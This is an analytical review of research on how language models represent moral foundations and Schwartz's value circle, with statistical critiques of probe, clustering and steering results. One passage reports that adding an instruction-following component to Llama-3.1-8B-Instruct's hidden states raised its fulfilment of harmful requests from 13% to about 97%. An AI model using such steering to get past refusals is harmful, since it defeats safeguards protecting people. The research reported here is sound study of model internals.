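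They also tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. They copied one head's output from the model's run on the better phrase into its run on the worse phrase and measured how much the verdict changed. The ten heads with the largest effect on an earlier set of moral phrases accounted for about the same share of the effect for the new moral pairs as for the other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without that word, these heads accounted for the same share even for pairs in which someone wins or loses a raffle and nobody's conduct is at issue.

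This fits the worry about emotional charge, though the two studies measured different things. As the earlier algebra showed, subtracting bad from good isolates approval, whereas subtracting neutral from wrongdoing mixes disapproval with whatever marks a text as moral. If most of Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences describe wrongdoing, general disapproval probably accounts for some of the 0.26. To find out how much, one could compute the approval direction in the same model, remove it from all six foundation directions and measure the cosines again.

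The models probably represent more than disapproval, because Liga and colleagues found that they also distinguish which norm is at stake. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete "is a matter of" for every phrase. Among the five kinds of norm, the model favored the one the annotators had chosen in 81 to 92% of prompts. The researchers also wrote 23 "twins" that describe the same act in nearly the same words, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. Language models, not people, had checked these twins, but topic or emotional vocabulary can't easily explain the result.

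The models also seem to mix emotion and morality somewhat in their answers. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding positive emotion to a situation made most models rate the behavior as more acceptable, and adding negative emotion made them rate it as less acceptable. Only one of four human annotators showed the same full pattern. Four people are too few to establish how humans differ from the models, and we can't tell from ratings alone which directions inside the models produced them.

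### When the shared component forms

If the shared component came only from the method, it should be present before training. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on 37 versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 training steps from step 0 to step 36,000.

| Training step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
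| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The untrained model has almost no shared component, and probes on it perform at chance. The shared component and probe accuracy then rise quickly, so training produces the similarity. Reblitz-Richardson takes the later decline to mean that the model first learns what moral texts have in common and then gradually separates its representations of the foundations.

Part of the rise in the cosine could come from better measurement, because probes with 73% accuracy have noisier directions than probes with 97%, and noise lowers the cosine. Noise is a less likely explanation for the decline, because accuracy hardly changed after step 5,000. But the decline is only 0.05, and in an earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the probes' random starting point, the cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 for reasons unrelated to the model. Fixing the starting point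 removed the jumps. Repeating the whole curve from several starting points would show whether the decline is real.

### Why clustering barely finds the foundations

Reblitz-Richardson also tried to find the foundations without using their labels. Two standard clustering algorithms sorted the 7B model's hidden states for the moral sentences into two to eight groups. Adjusted mutual information measures how well these groups match the foundations. It is about 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. The best layer reached 0.032, and most layers were near zero.

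Clustering can fail to recover moral foundations even when a probe would classify them perfectly. Suppose two numbers describe each sentence. The first is near 0 for scenes at home and near 10 for scenes at work, and the second is near 0 for loyalty and near 2 for care. If all four combinations are equally common, the setting contributes a variance of about 25 and the foundation only about 1. An algorithm that divides the sentences into two compact groups will separate home from work, and its groups will match the foundations no better than chance. A probe trained on the foundation labels can use the second number alone and sort every sentence correctly.

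In real hidden states, many things besides setting vary from sentence to sentence, including length, style and the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson explains the result by saying that the foundations can be readable and still account for little of the total variation. The paper adds that clustering picks up the shared moral component instead. That is harder to accept, because every sentence in this test was moral, so a shared component could only divide them by how strongly each one has it.

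The contrast with the near-perfect probes is also less striking because the two methods had different tasks. The probes told moral sentences from neutral ones, while the clustering had to tell one kind of moral sentence from another. A probe trained to sort moral sentences into the six foundations would be a fairer comparison.

### Five foundations on Reddit

Yu and colleagues used larger models and a much harder test. They studied seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with published one-sentence scenarios about something "you see" someone do, covering five moral foundations and breaches of social convention. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote more in the same style, and human reviewers checked them. Each category ended up with between 216 and 242 scenarios.

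To check for emotional tone, they ran VADER, a program that scores sentiment using rules and word lists. Loyalty scenarios were mildly positive on average, authority scenarios mildly negative, and the rest near zero. These scores make it less likely that the scenarios all share a negative tone, but VADER mostly scores individual words, and a sentence about deserting one's friends can contain positive words.

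Yu and colleagues computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state of the convention scenarios from that of the foundation's scenarios. They then applied these directions to Reddit posts that people had confidently labeled with a single foundation. If the care direction captures care, posts about care should score higher along it than posts in a baseline group, which the paper calls "social norm" in some places and "non-moral" in others.

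They measured the gap with a Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. They divided this by the typical spread within the groups to make models comparable. The gap was statistically significant in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, with standardized distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median distance, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24.

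A significant gap can be very small. Yu and colleagues also report the AUC, the chance that a random post from the foundation scores higher than a random baseline post. Guessing gives 0.5, and all 35 combinations exceeded 0.55. At 0.55 the moral post wins 55 times out of 100, so the two groups overlap almost completely. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their means differ by d of those spreads, then

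AUC = Φ(d/√2), and the best cutoff sorts a share Φ(d/2) of posts correctly

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and the two groups are equally large. A d of 0.16 gives an AUC of about 0.55 and 53% of posts sorted correctly. Even 0.71, the largest distance, gives an AUC of only about 0.69 and 64% sorted correctly. The typical result for loyalty was an AUC of 0.56.

These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest distance for each combination, among layers where the difference had the expected sign, and reported the distance on the same posts. If a direction carried no information and each group had 500 posts, d at any one layer would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest value among 32 independent layers would average about 0.13. Neighboring layers are far from independent, so the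 true inflation is smaller. It still matters for a result of 0.16, but it cannot explain one of 0.71. Choosing the layer on half of the posts and measuring the distance on the other half would remove the problem.

The sign was often wrong. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the foundation's posts scored below the baseline in 33% of layer-foundation combinations. This never happened in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which also had the largest distances on average.

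The directions came from tidy one-sentence scenarios, whereas Reddit posts are long, messy and about other things. Probes trained on Reddit posts might do much better, so the low numbers do not show that these models hardly register moral content. Reblitz-Richardson's tidy sentences give an equally incomplete but more favorable picture, because a direction that almost perfectly separates sentences written to the same template may be of little use for recognizing disloyalty in ordinary writing.

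### What instruction training changes

Since all 35 combinations come from base models, Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure arises when a model learns to predict text and that later training only adjusts it. The adjustment differs between families. The standardized distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five distances fell by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B barely changed, and the other Qwen models mostly showed small declines.

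The paper's choice of layers makes declines from base to instruct models look larger. It compares each pair of models at the layer where the base model scored highest. The base model's score is therefore the highest of many, while the instruct model's score is simply its score at that same layer. Even if training changed nothing on average, the instruct model would tend to score lower. The gains for Llama and Mistral are more convincing because they run against this bias. The small declines in the larger Qwen models are weak evidence of a real decline, although a drop of 0.34 is probably too large for the choice of layers to explain.

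Instruction training also made the Llama directions more reliable, reducing the share of cases with the wrong sign from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. The general mechanism for judging good and bad seems to change less. Liga and colleagues compared how much each attention head affected moral verdicts in base models and their instruct versions, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

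### Does separability support pluralism?

Yu and colleagues argue that separable moral directions support pluralist theories of human morality over theories based on harm. Their Reddit results do not support this, because the test compares moral posts with a baseline and so cannot distinguish five moral directions from one. If a model's only moral direction were perceived harm, posts about cruelty, cheating and betrayal would all still score above the baseline along it, and all 35 combinations would show a gap.

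They also compared the foundations with each other, but separating pairs of foundations would not be enough to show several directions either. If posts about sanctity typically involve less harm than posts about care, the two groups will sit at different points along the same line, and a direction computed from their difference will separate them. Evidence against a single axis has to come from directions that point different ways. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines provide some, since even a cosine of 0.5 would leave half of each direction's squared length outside the component they share.

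It would still be unclear whether the remaining parts reflect morality or only topic. Sentences about loyalty mention teams, friends and countries, while sentences about sanctity mention bodies, food and religion. Sentences about five different hobbies would also produce separable directions. Liga and colleagues had the same problem with individual neurons. They found that between 13 and 1,900 neurons responded differently to moral pairs about care than to other moral pairs, but concluded that such counts cannot separate differences in moral standard from differences in topic.

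Distances between moral foundations can test pluralism only if closeness counts against treating two foundations as distinct. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, with distances as low as 0.06. But Yu and colleagues attribute this closeness to training that rewards compliance, and write in an appendix that these patterns are not "a direct test" of Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human morality. That caution is right, and it applies equally to the separations they cite in favor of pluralism.

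A better test would use pairs of sentences matched like the seatbelt twins. Both sentences in a pair would describe the same act, victim and damage, but the person acting would have promised loyalty to the victim in only one. Readers would rate the harm in each sentence. If a loyalty direction still separated the two sentences in pairs rated equally harmful, the model would be representing something about loyalty beyond perceived harm. This would show what a model can learn from human writing, but pluralists would still need evidence from people that human moral judgment works the same way.

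## Which moral concepts lie close together, and whether the pattern repeats

An average cosine of 0.26 among six moral directions could come from fifteen nearly equal cosines, or from a few close pairs and many distant ones. Moral Foundations Theory predicts closer pairs inside its two groups, the individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) and the binding ones (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson measured these cosines between probe directions at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, whose layers run from 0 to 15:

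| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| Fairness | 0.264 | 1 | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
| Liberty | 0.221 | 0.236 | 1 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Loyalty | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.317 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.242 |
| Authority | 0.188 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 1 | 0.298 |
| Sanctity | 0.229 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.298 | 1 |

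The six pairs within the theory's groups have an average cosine of 0.265, and the nine pairs across groups average 0.260, so the predicted grouping is absent at this layer. The binding pairs average 0.290, but the individualizing pairs average only 0.240. Care, fairness and liberty are therefore slightly less similar to one another, on average, than to the binding foundations.

The six foundations can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and three of these fit the table better than the theory's split. The best puts care, fairness and loyalty in one group and liberty, authority and sanctity in the other, with a gap of 0.030 between the average for pairs within a group and the average for pairs in different groups. Across all 16 layers, the gap for the theory's split stayed between −0.014 and 0.007, and the split never ranked above fourth. In the 7B model, its best rank was third.

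### How much of the table is noise

Ten divisions are too few for a significant result, but we can still ask how large a grouping the data allow. Reblitz-Richardson gives an error range for the average cosine, though not for single pairs. When the sentences are resampled, the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.22 to 0.25, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.008. If the fifteen pairs had independent errors, a single cosine would have a standard error of

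0.008 × √15 ≈ 0.03

and the difference between two cosines would have one of about 0.04. The errors are not fully independent, because each direction enters five pairs, so these figures are rough.

A difference of 0.03 between two pairs could easily be noise on this estimate. The table still contains some signal, because its fifteen cosines have a standard deviation of 0.045, and errors of 0.03 would account for a little under half of that variance. The gap of 0.005 between the theory's groups would have a standard error of about 0.016, so a true gap of 0.03 remains possible, but one of 0.10 is very unlikely.

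Across the fifteen pairs, the cosines at layers 7 and 15 correlate at 0.96, and those at layers 0 and 7 at 0.74. This agreement is weaker evidence of a consistent pattern than it seems, because every layer processes the same sentences. If the loyalty sentences happen to mention bosses unusually often, loyalty may look close to authority at every layer.

Reblitz-Richardson also applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest items or groups. Care and sanctity shared a cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The paper calls this the most consistent pattern and suggests that it arises because care protects people from harm and sanctity protects sacred things from degradation. The cosines give this reading little support, since the values for care and sanctity at layers 0, 7 and 15 are 0.201, 0.229 and 0.195, below the average each time.

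They may share a cluster because neither is close to anything else. At layers 7 and 15, care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations. The clustering algorithm, Ward's method, can pair up such leftovers. Suppose that loyalty and authority, with a cosine of 0.33, have already merged, and that care has a cosine of 0.23 with each of them. The algorithm works with distances of 1 minus the cosine, and puts care at a distance from the merged pair of

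√[(4 × 0.77² − 0.67²) / 3] ≈ 0.80

If sanctity is in the same position, the algorithm will join care to sanctity even when their cosine is only 0.21 and both are closer to loyalty and to authority. The pairing could also arise by chance, because a random split of the foundations into two groups of three would put any given pair in the same cluster 40% of the time, and neighboring layers would tend to repeat the result.

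### Distances between Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues also compared their five foundations, which exclude liberty, with each other. For each pair, they scored Reddit posts along a direction that contrasts the two foundations and measured the gap between the two groups of posts, again at the most favorable layer.

Sanctity lay apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness was nearer to authority than to care in every model except the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Yu and colleagues summarize the typical arrangement as care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. This arrangement does not match the theory's two groups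 either.

These counts make the agreement look broader than it is. Base and instruct versions of the same model tend to resemble each other. All 14 models also received the same scenarios and Reddit posts, so any quirk in that material would show up in every model's results.

A small distance is also ambiguous. Let μₐ and μ_b be the average hidden states of posts about two foundations, v the direction computed from the scenarios, and σ the spread of the scores within each group. If the two groups have scores of roughly the same shape, then

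distance ≈ |v·(μₐ − μ_b)| / σ = ‖μₐ − μ_b‖ · |cos θ| / σ

where θ is the angle between v and the line joining the two averages. The distance is small if the model represents the two kinds of post alike. It is also small if the model separates them along some other line, so that the direction from the scenarios misses the difference. With averages 1.5 spreads apart along their own line and the same spread along v, a cosine of 0.1 would shrink the measured distance to 0.15.

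The loyalty direction may have transferred poorly, since it did worst against the baseline. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, its gap from the baseline fluctuated around zero in the late layers. Authority transferred better, and its distance of 0.82 from sanctity shows that at least one contrast involving authority carries over to Reddit. So the distance of 0.07 between loyalty and authority does not establish that their directions coincide. A new classifier, trained on half of the loyalty and authority posts and tested on the other half, would help decide between the two explanations. If it separated them well, the small distance would come from poor transfer.

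### Where the two studies agree

Reblitz-Richardson used different models, texts and measures from Yu and colleagues, so the relations they agree on deserve more trust than either set of results alone. If liberty is left out, loyalty and authority have the highest cosine of any pair in OLMo-2 1B at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson prints a table (0.264, 0.329 and 0.415). Yu and colleagues also find these two concepts very close, but they describe a near-collapse, and a cosine of 0.329 is far from that because it means an angle of about 71 degrees.

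Both studies also find that fairness is closer to authority than to care. In OLMo-2 1B, fairness has a cosine of 0.292 with authority and 0.264 with care at layer 7, a difference small enough that it could be noise. The order is the same at layers 0 and 15, but those measurements use the same sentences as layer 7, so they aren't independent evidence. Yu and colleagues' results make the order more credible because they come from different texts.

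The two studies partly disagree about sanctity. Yu and colleagues find it far from authority in most models, but in OLMo-2 1B its cosine with authority is 0.298, the fourth highest of the fifteen. However, sanctity's average cosine with all the other foundations is only 0.243, and care's is lower still at 0.230, so both studies place care and sanctity relatively far from the other foundations. The cosines fit Yu and colleagues' description, in which care and sanctity are each separate, better than they fit Reblitz-Richardson's pairing of the two.

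Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of loyalty and authority partly to later training that rewards compliance. This training cannot be the whole cause, because the two concepts are also close in the base models, including OLMo-2 1B.

Shared subject matter is a simpler possible explanation. Sentences about disloyalty and disobedience often involve teams, employers, families and governments. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that topic can outweigh even direct moral opposition in a model's representations. They studied 23 open models with up to 235 billion parameters, using short descriptions of actions that crowd workers had judged and assigned to moral foundations. They subtracted the overall mean from the hidden states, then averaged the clearest good examples and the clearest bad examples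 separately for each foundation and measured the cosine between the two averages.

| Foundation | Average cosine between its good and bad examples |
|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 |

Subtracting the overall mean tends to lower cosines, so it does not explain the positive values. In most of these models, respecting authority and defying it lie in the same region of the space, even though they have opposite moral values. Different foundations that share a topic can therefore lie close together too. Liberty and authority have a cosine of 0.324 in OLMo-2 1B, the second highest in the table, although the theory puts them in opposite groups. Both concern people with power over others, so their closeness is poor evidence that the model treats the two values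 as compatible.

### Other methods and other texts

The pattern would be more convincing if different methods produced it. Probe directions and differences of means for the same foundation had cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 in OLMo-2 1B, and neither set of directions formed the theory's two groups at any layer. The leading axis from PCA on the paired differences covered only 8 to 11% of the variance and had cosines of just 0.07 to 0.26 with the probe directions, ignoring sign. This poor result is less worrying than it looks, given the weakness of PCA on paired differences described earlier.

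The results are less consistent when the texts change. In the 7B model, the cosine between a foundation's direction in Reblitz-Richardson's main collection and its direction in the psychologists' 30 scenarios was 0.21 for liberty, 0.20 for sanctity, 0.19 for care, 0.17 for loyalty, 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority. These values are larger than random directions would typically give, so they are probably not all due to chance. But the two directions for authority are about 86 degrees apart, and both of the relations on which the two studies agree involve authority.

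Noise accounts for some of the mismatch, because there are only five scenarios per foundation. Suppose that two directions from separate sets of five scenarios would have a cosine of 0.2, and two from separate sets of 32 sentence pairs would have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing directions across the collections would then multiply the true cosine by √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.32, so a measured value of 0.17 could reflect a true value of about 0.5. The real factor is unknown, and estimating it would take more scenarios.

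The angles among the foundations could repeat even if the individual directions did not, because rotating all the directions together leaves the angles unchanged. Correlating the fifteen cosines from one collection with the fifteen from the other would test whether the angles repeat. Reblitz-Richardson instead bases the replication on the positive average cosine and the shared leading axis, neither of which shows whether the same pairs are close. The correlation would also allow a stronger test than the one for the two groups. Six foundations can be relabeled in 720 ways, so comparing the real correlation with those from all the relabelings could give a p-value as low as about 0.001.

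Reblitz-Richardson also tested the probes on short narratives of moral dilemmas, each matched with a neutral version. For every foundation, the moral version scored higher along the probe direction in more than 95% of pairs. However, the authority and loyalty probes classified single texts at close to chance with their original cutoffs, because the scores of all the narratives had shifted. The directions can therefore distinguish moral from neutral text in another style of writing. A component shared by all six foundations would be enough for that, so the result is no evidence that the differences between foundations carry over.

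### What context does to the pattern

All these measurements give each concept one position in the space, but a word's hidden state depends on the words before it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how context shifts the hidden states of about 1,000 English words. Each word appeared in a neutral prompt and in five others, each drawing attention to its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The shift is the word's hidden state in one of these five prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral one.

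The words moved in different directions, and in each model the leading axis of the shifts explained only 7 to 15% of their variance. More abstract words moved in more varied directions. Concreteness correlated with this variety at −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models reported in detail. Loyalty and fairness are abstract, so the angles between moral concepts may depend on context more than the angles between concrete concepts such as chairs and hammers.

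Hu and colleagues also found that the shifts follow a similar pattern in different models. To predict how an unseen word would move in Llama-3.1-8B, they found the words that moved similarly to it in Qwen2.5-7B and averaged those words' shifts in Llama, weighting more similar words more heavily. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which scored near zero. The same held for a Mistral model and a Gemma model. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) reports a related result: when Gemma-2-2B was given lists of words that each illustrated a concept, the similarities among the resulting shifts correlated with the similarities among the concepts themselves at every layer.

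The relations among words in a fixed context were also similar across models. Hu and colleagues compared tables of word similarities from 23 base models in six families, using a score that is 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for tables that match up to a change of scale. For most pairs of models, the score stayed above 0.7 through most of the layers. This is broader evidence of similarity across model families than the moral studies provide, but it concerns general vocabulary. Two models could both represent winter as nearer to snow than to a hammer but differ on whether fairness is nearer to care or to authority. Differences among moral concepts are finer, so a comparison dominated by large differences could miss them.

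### Comparison with people

The human evidence on the two groups is mixed. Atari and colleagues found a single cluster in most of their 19 populations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analyzed questionnaires from 11,496 people. They found support for individualizing and binding as higher-level factors, but the five foundations fitted their data poorly. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and one question about authority grouped with loyalty to country. The blurred boundary between loyalty and authority in models therefore has some parallel in people.

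In *The Meanings of Morality*, Hoover, Horton and Dehghani looked for the theory's structure in word vectors learned by a neural network. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many variables by a few hidden ones, and found that the moral words partly matched the theory. The newer results also partly match it. Loyalty and authority are close, as the theory predicts, but care and fairness are not especially close.

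Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reach a more favorable conclusion, reporting a hierarchical arrangement consistent with Moral Foundations Theory in several mid-sized models. They also compared the models with brain activity and found that their middle layers best matched the pattern of similarities in the posterior cingulate cortex. The same layers predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

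Their method, representational similarity analysis, measures how similar the items in a set are to one another in each of two systems, then compares the results. Reblitz-Richardson instead compares directions after subtracting matched neutral text, which removes much of the topic and style that similarities between whole texts retain. The two methods could therefore disagree about the same model. A match with the brain could also come from anything that varies across the items, such as how severe or upsetting the acts are, so it would not by itself show that brains and models relate loyalty to fairness in the same way. Karpov (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, found that moral fine-tuning did not significantly improve the match with brain scans, although larger models generally matched better.

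Agreement with human ratings has been high in some comparisons and low in others, depending on the question. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "unethical" to build a moral direction in a model that turns texts into vectors. Sentences' scores along this direction correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings of how moral the sentences were, and hardly at all with ratings of their grammar. This is good evidence that the vectors represent moral goodness separately from grammatical correctness, but the study had only one moral direction, so it could not compare moral concepts with each other.

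Li and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they compared whole tables of similarities. In four models, similarities between actions correlated at only about 0.05 to 0.06 with similarities derived from human judgments. To calculate the human-derived similarities, they gave each action a list of ten numbers, one for the good side and one for the bad side of each foundation, and measured the distance between lists. A clear case of care has a 1 in one position and a clear case of harm has a 1 in another, so they are √2 apart. A clear case of care is also √2 from a clear case of fairness or subversion.

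In the human data, all ten categories are therefore equally far apart. The low correlation shows that the models do not group actions by category and degree as the human judgments do, but it cannot show whether people would put fairness nearer to care or to authority. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people directly how similar a betrayal is to a fraud or an act of disobedience, and none of these studies did.

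## Honesty and the circle of human values

Moral Foundations Theory predicts only which concepts belong together. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values predicts a more demanding pattern. It places ten values in a fixed order around a circle, which determines which are close and which are opposed.

### What the circle predicts

The order is self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (personal success), power (status and control), security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Universalism is next to self-direction, which closes the circle. Neighboring values serve compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence, power is opposite universalism, and hedonism is opposite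 tradition.

The values fall into four domains: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, turn the circle into distances. They use a finer version of the theory with 19 values, but the same rule works for any number n. If we number the values in order,

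d(i, j) = 2 · min(|i − j|, n − |i − j|) / n

With ten values, neighbors are 0.2 apart and opposites are 1 apart.

We can also translate the circle into cosines. Suppose a fraction c of each direction's squared length is common to all ten values, a fraction b lies in the plane of the circle, and the rest belongs to that value alone. If Δ is the angle between two values on the circle, their directions have a cosine of

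c + b · cos Δ

The cosine between two values should fall steadily as we move around the circle from neighbors to opposites, but it need not become negative.

There are 10!/20 = 181,440 distinct ways to arrange ten items around a circle, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. A perfect match with the circle would therefore be very strong evidence, whereas a perfect match with the two groups of foundations could happen by chance one time in ten.

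The theory describes people's motives, though, and Yeste and Rosso stress that a single text can express opposing values. A speech may praise both ambition and kindness, for example. A model trained on such texts need not represent the two values as opposites.

### Values a model shows and values it is told to adopt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle in chat models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the models 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots, either with no instruction about values or with an instruction that named and defined one value and told the model to prioritize it. They call the values in the first set of answers "intrinsic" and those in the second "prompted".

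GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each answer expressed the value. It agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of a sample of 300 answers. Han and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer. For each value and condition, they then subtracted the mean for answers that didn't express the value from the mean for answers that did. These vectors come from text that the model wrote, unlike the foundation directions discussed so far, which came from sentences that the model read.

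Each value now has an intrinsic vector a and a prompted vector b. Han and colleagues split the pair into a shared axis and a differing axis with singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. If a and b have equal length and are less than 90 degrees apart, the two axes are simply

shared = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖, differing = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

up to sign. If b is longer than a, the shared axis tilts toward b.

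The overlap affects what the models write. Adding the vectors to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its scores on an English Schwartz questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points for intrinsic vectors and 2.44 for prompted ones, on a six-point scale. When the researchers removed from each vector its overlap with the other, these gains fell to 0.23 and 1.31. The English vectors also raised this model's scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, but in the 1.5B model the intrinsic vectors lowered the average score in all four languages.

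Prompting adds largely the same component for every value. The ten differences b − a have an average pairwise cosine of 0.476. Han and colleagues suspected that this common component reflects obedience to instructions, so they added it to the models' hidden states while asking for harmful content. On one standard set of harmful requests, the share that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled at least once in nine attempts rose from 13% to about 97%.

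### How closely the values follow the circle

The ten shared axes lie close to a plane. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two components of a PCA cover 72.5% of their variance, compared with 2/9, or about 22%, for ten perpendicular axes. Plotted on this plane, the values cluster roughly by domain. The differing axes do not form a circle, and two components cover much less of their variance. The obedience that the differing axes have in common cannot explain the missing circle, because PCA first subtracts whatever all ten axes share, and what remains could still have formed one. Han and colleagues support the contrast between the shared and differing axes with a plot, not a fit statistic.

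Han and colleagues used Procrustes analysis to measure the fit for the shared axes. This method rotates, flips and rescales the plotted points to bring them as close as possible to their positions in the theory. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the remaining distances grow. They compared the real axes with random perpendicular axes and with the real axes after shuffling the value labels.

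| Model | Shared axes | Random axes | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four domains* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| *Ten values* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

Four points are easy to fit, and even random axes score above 0.5, so the high scores for the four domains are weaker evidence than they look. There are also only three distinct ways to order four points around a circle, so a random arrangement has a one-in-three chance of matching the right order.

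The ten values are the real test, and here the fit is modest. In two of the three models the shared axes barely beat random ones. They beat the shuffled labels more clearly, and Han and colleagues conclude that the order matches the theory significantly better than chance. Their 95% interval for the shuffled labels in the 7B model is only 0.160 to 0.181. An interval that narrow can only describe how precisely they know the average, because single shuffles vary far more. For ten evenly spread points, a rough calculation that treats the shuffled coordinates as bell-shaped gives

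chance of scoring at least r ≈ 1 − (1 − e^(−9r))²

The average under this formula is 1/6, which matches the last column of the table. If each reported score describes a single arrangement, about 14% of random orders would fit at least as well as the 7B model's order, 21% at least as well as the 1.5B model's, and 19% at least as well as Llama's. The three results also share questions and a judge, so they are not independent. There is good evidence for a plane, but only weak evidence that the values follow Schwartz's order on it.

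### A model trained on value data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, report the circle in a different kind of model. They build programs that imitate particular people. One component, the verifier, scores how well a proposed action suits a person's values and situation. Their data cover 15,571 users of Yelp, Foursquare and Reddit, whose values an automated tool inferred from the records. In training, the verifier learned to give higher scores to the candidate actions that most resembled what the person actually did.

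To test for the circle, Zhang and colleagues projected the verifier's vectors for the values onto a plane and read off their order. They rotated this order to fit the theory as well as possible and counted the pairs of values that were still the wrong way round. The score is

1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

It rose from 0.48 before training to 0.75 afterwards. Power and security were left out because their measurements were unstable. Achievement moved next to self-direction, and hedonism ended up beside tradition, its opposite in the theory.

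A score of 0.75 is close to chance. Eight values form 28 pairs, so 7 pairs were in the wrong order. Random orders average about 8 such pairs, a score of about 0.71, because the method picks the best rotation. The method does not allow for mirror images, so a perfect circle read in the opposite direction would score 0.57. The score of 0.48 before training is lower than both and does not correspond to a whole number of pairs. The published scores may therefore be averages or follow a slightly different rule, in which case the chance level would differ too.

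Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of what a model learns from predicting text, because the verifier learned from records already labeled with Schwartz's ten values. If users who score high on benevolence also tend to score high on universalism, the verifier can learn that relation from the labels. Han and colleagues' design suits the question better because they applied such labels only after their models were trained. But their three main models are instruct models, so one would have to repeat the fit on base models before crediting text prediction alone.

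### Wording and company

Similar wording can produce the circle without any model of human motives. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) applied text-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, to the items of a Schwartz questionnaire, and the circle appeared in the vectors. Three varieties of universalism lay close together, and two varieties of power lay roughly opposite them. Random vectors gave no meaningful values.

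The definitions that Han and colleagues used overlap in the same way. Those for benevolence and universalism both mention "welfare", and those for achievement, power and conformity all contain the word "social". The models were given these definitions only in the prompted condition, so the wording could not directly affect their answers in the intrinsic condition. But GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in both conditions, using the definitions and a prompt to act as an expert on Schwartz's theory. Any tendency to label answers according to the theory would therefore affect both vectors and could contribute to the shared axis. The verifier received scores for the values, not descriptions of them, so wording could influence it only through the tool that inferred those scores.

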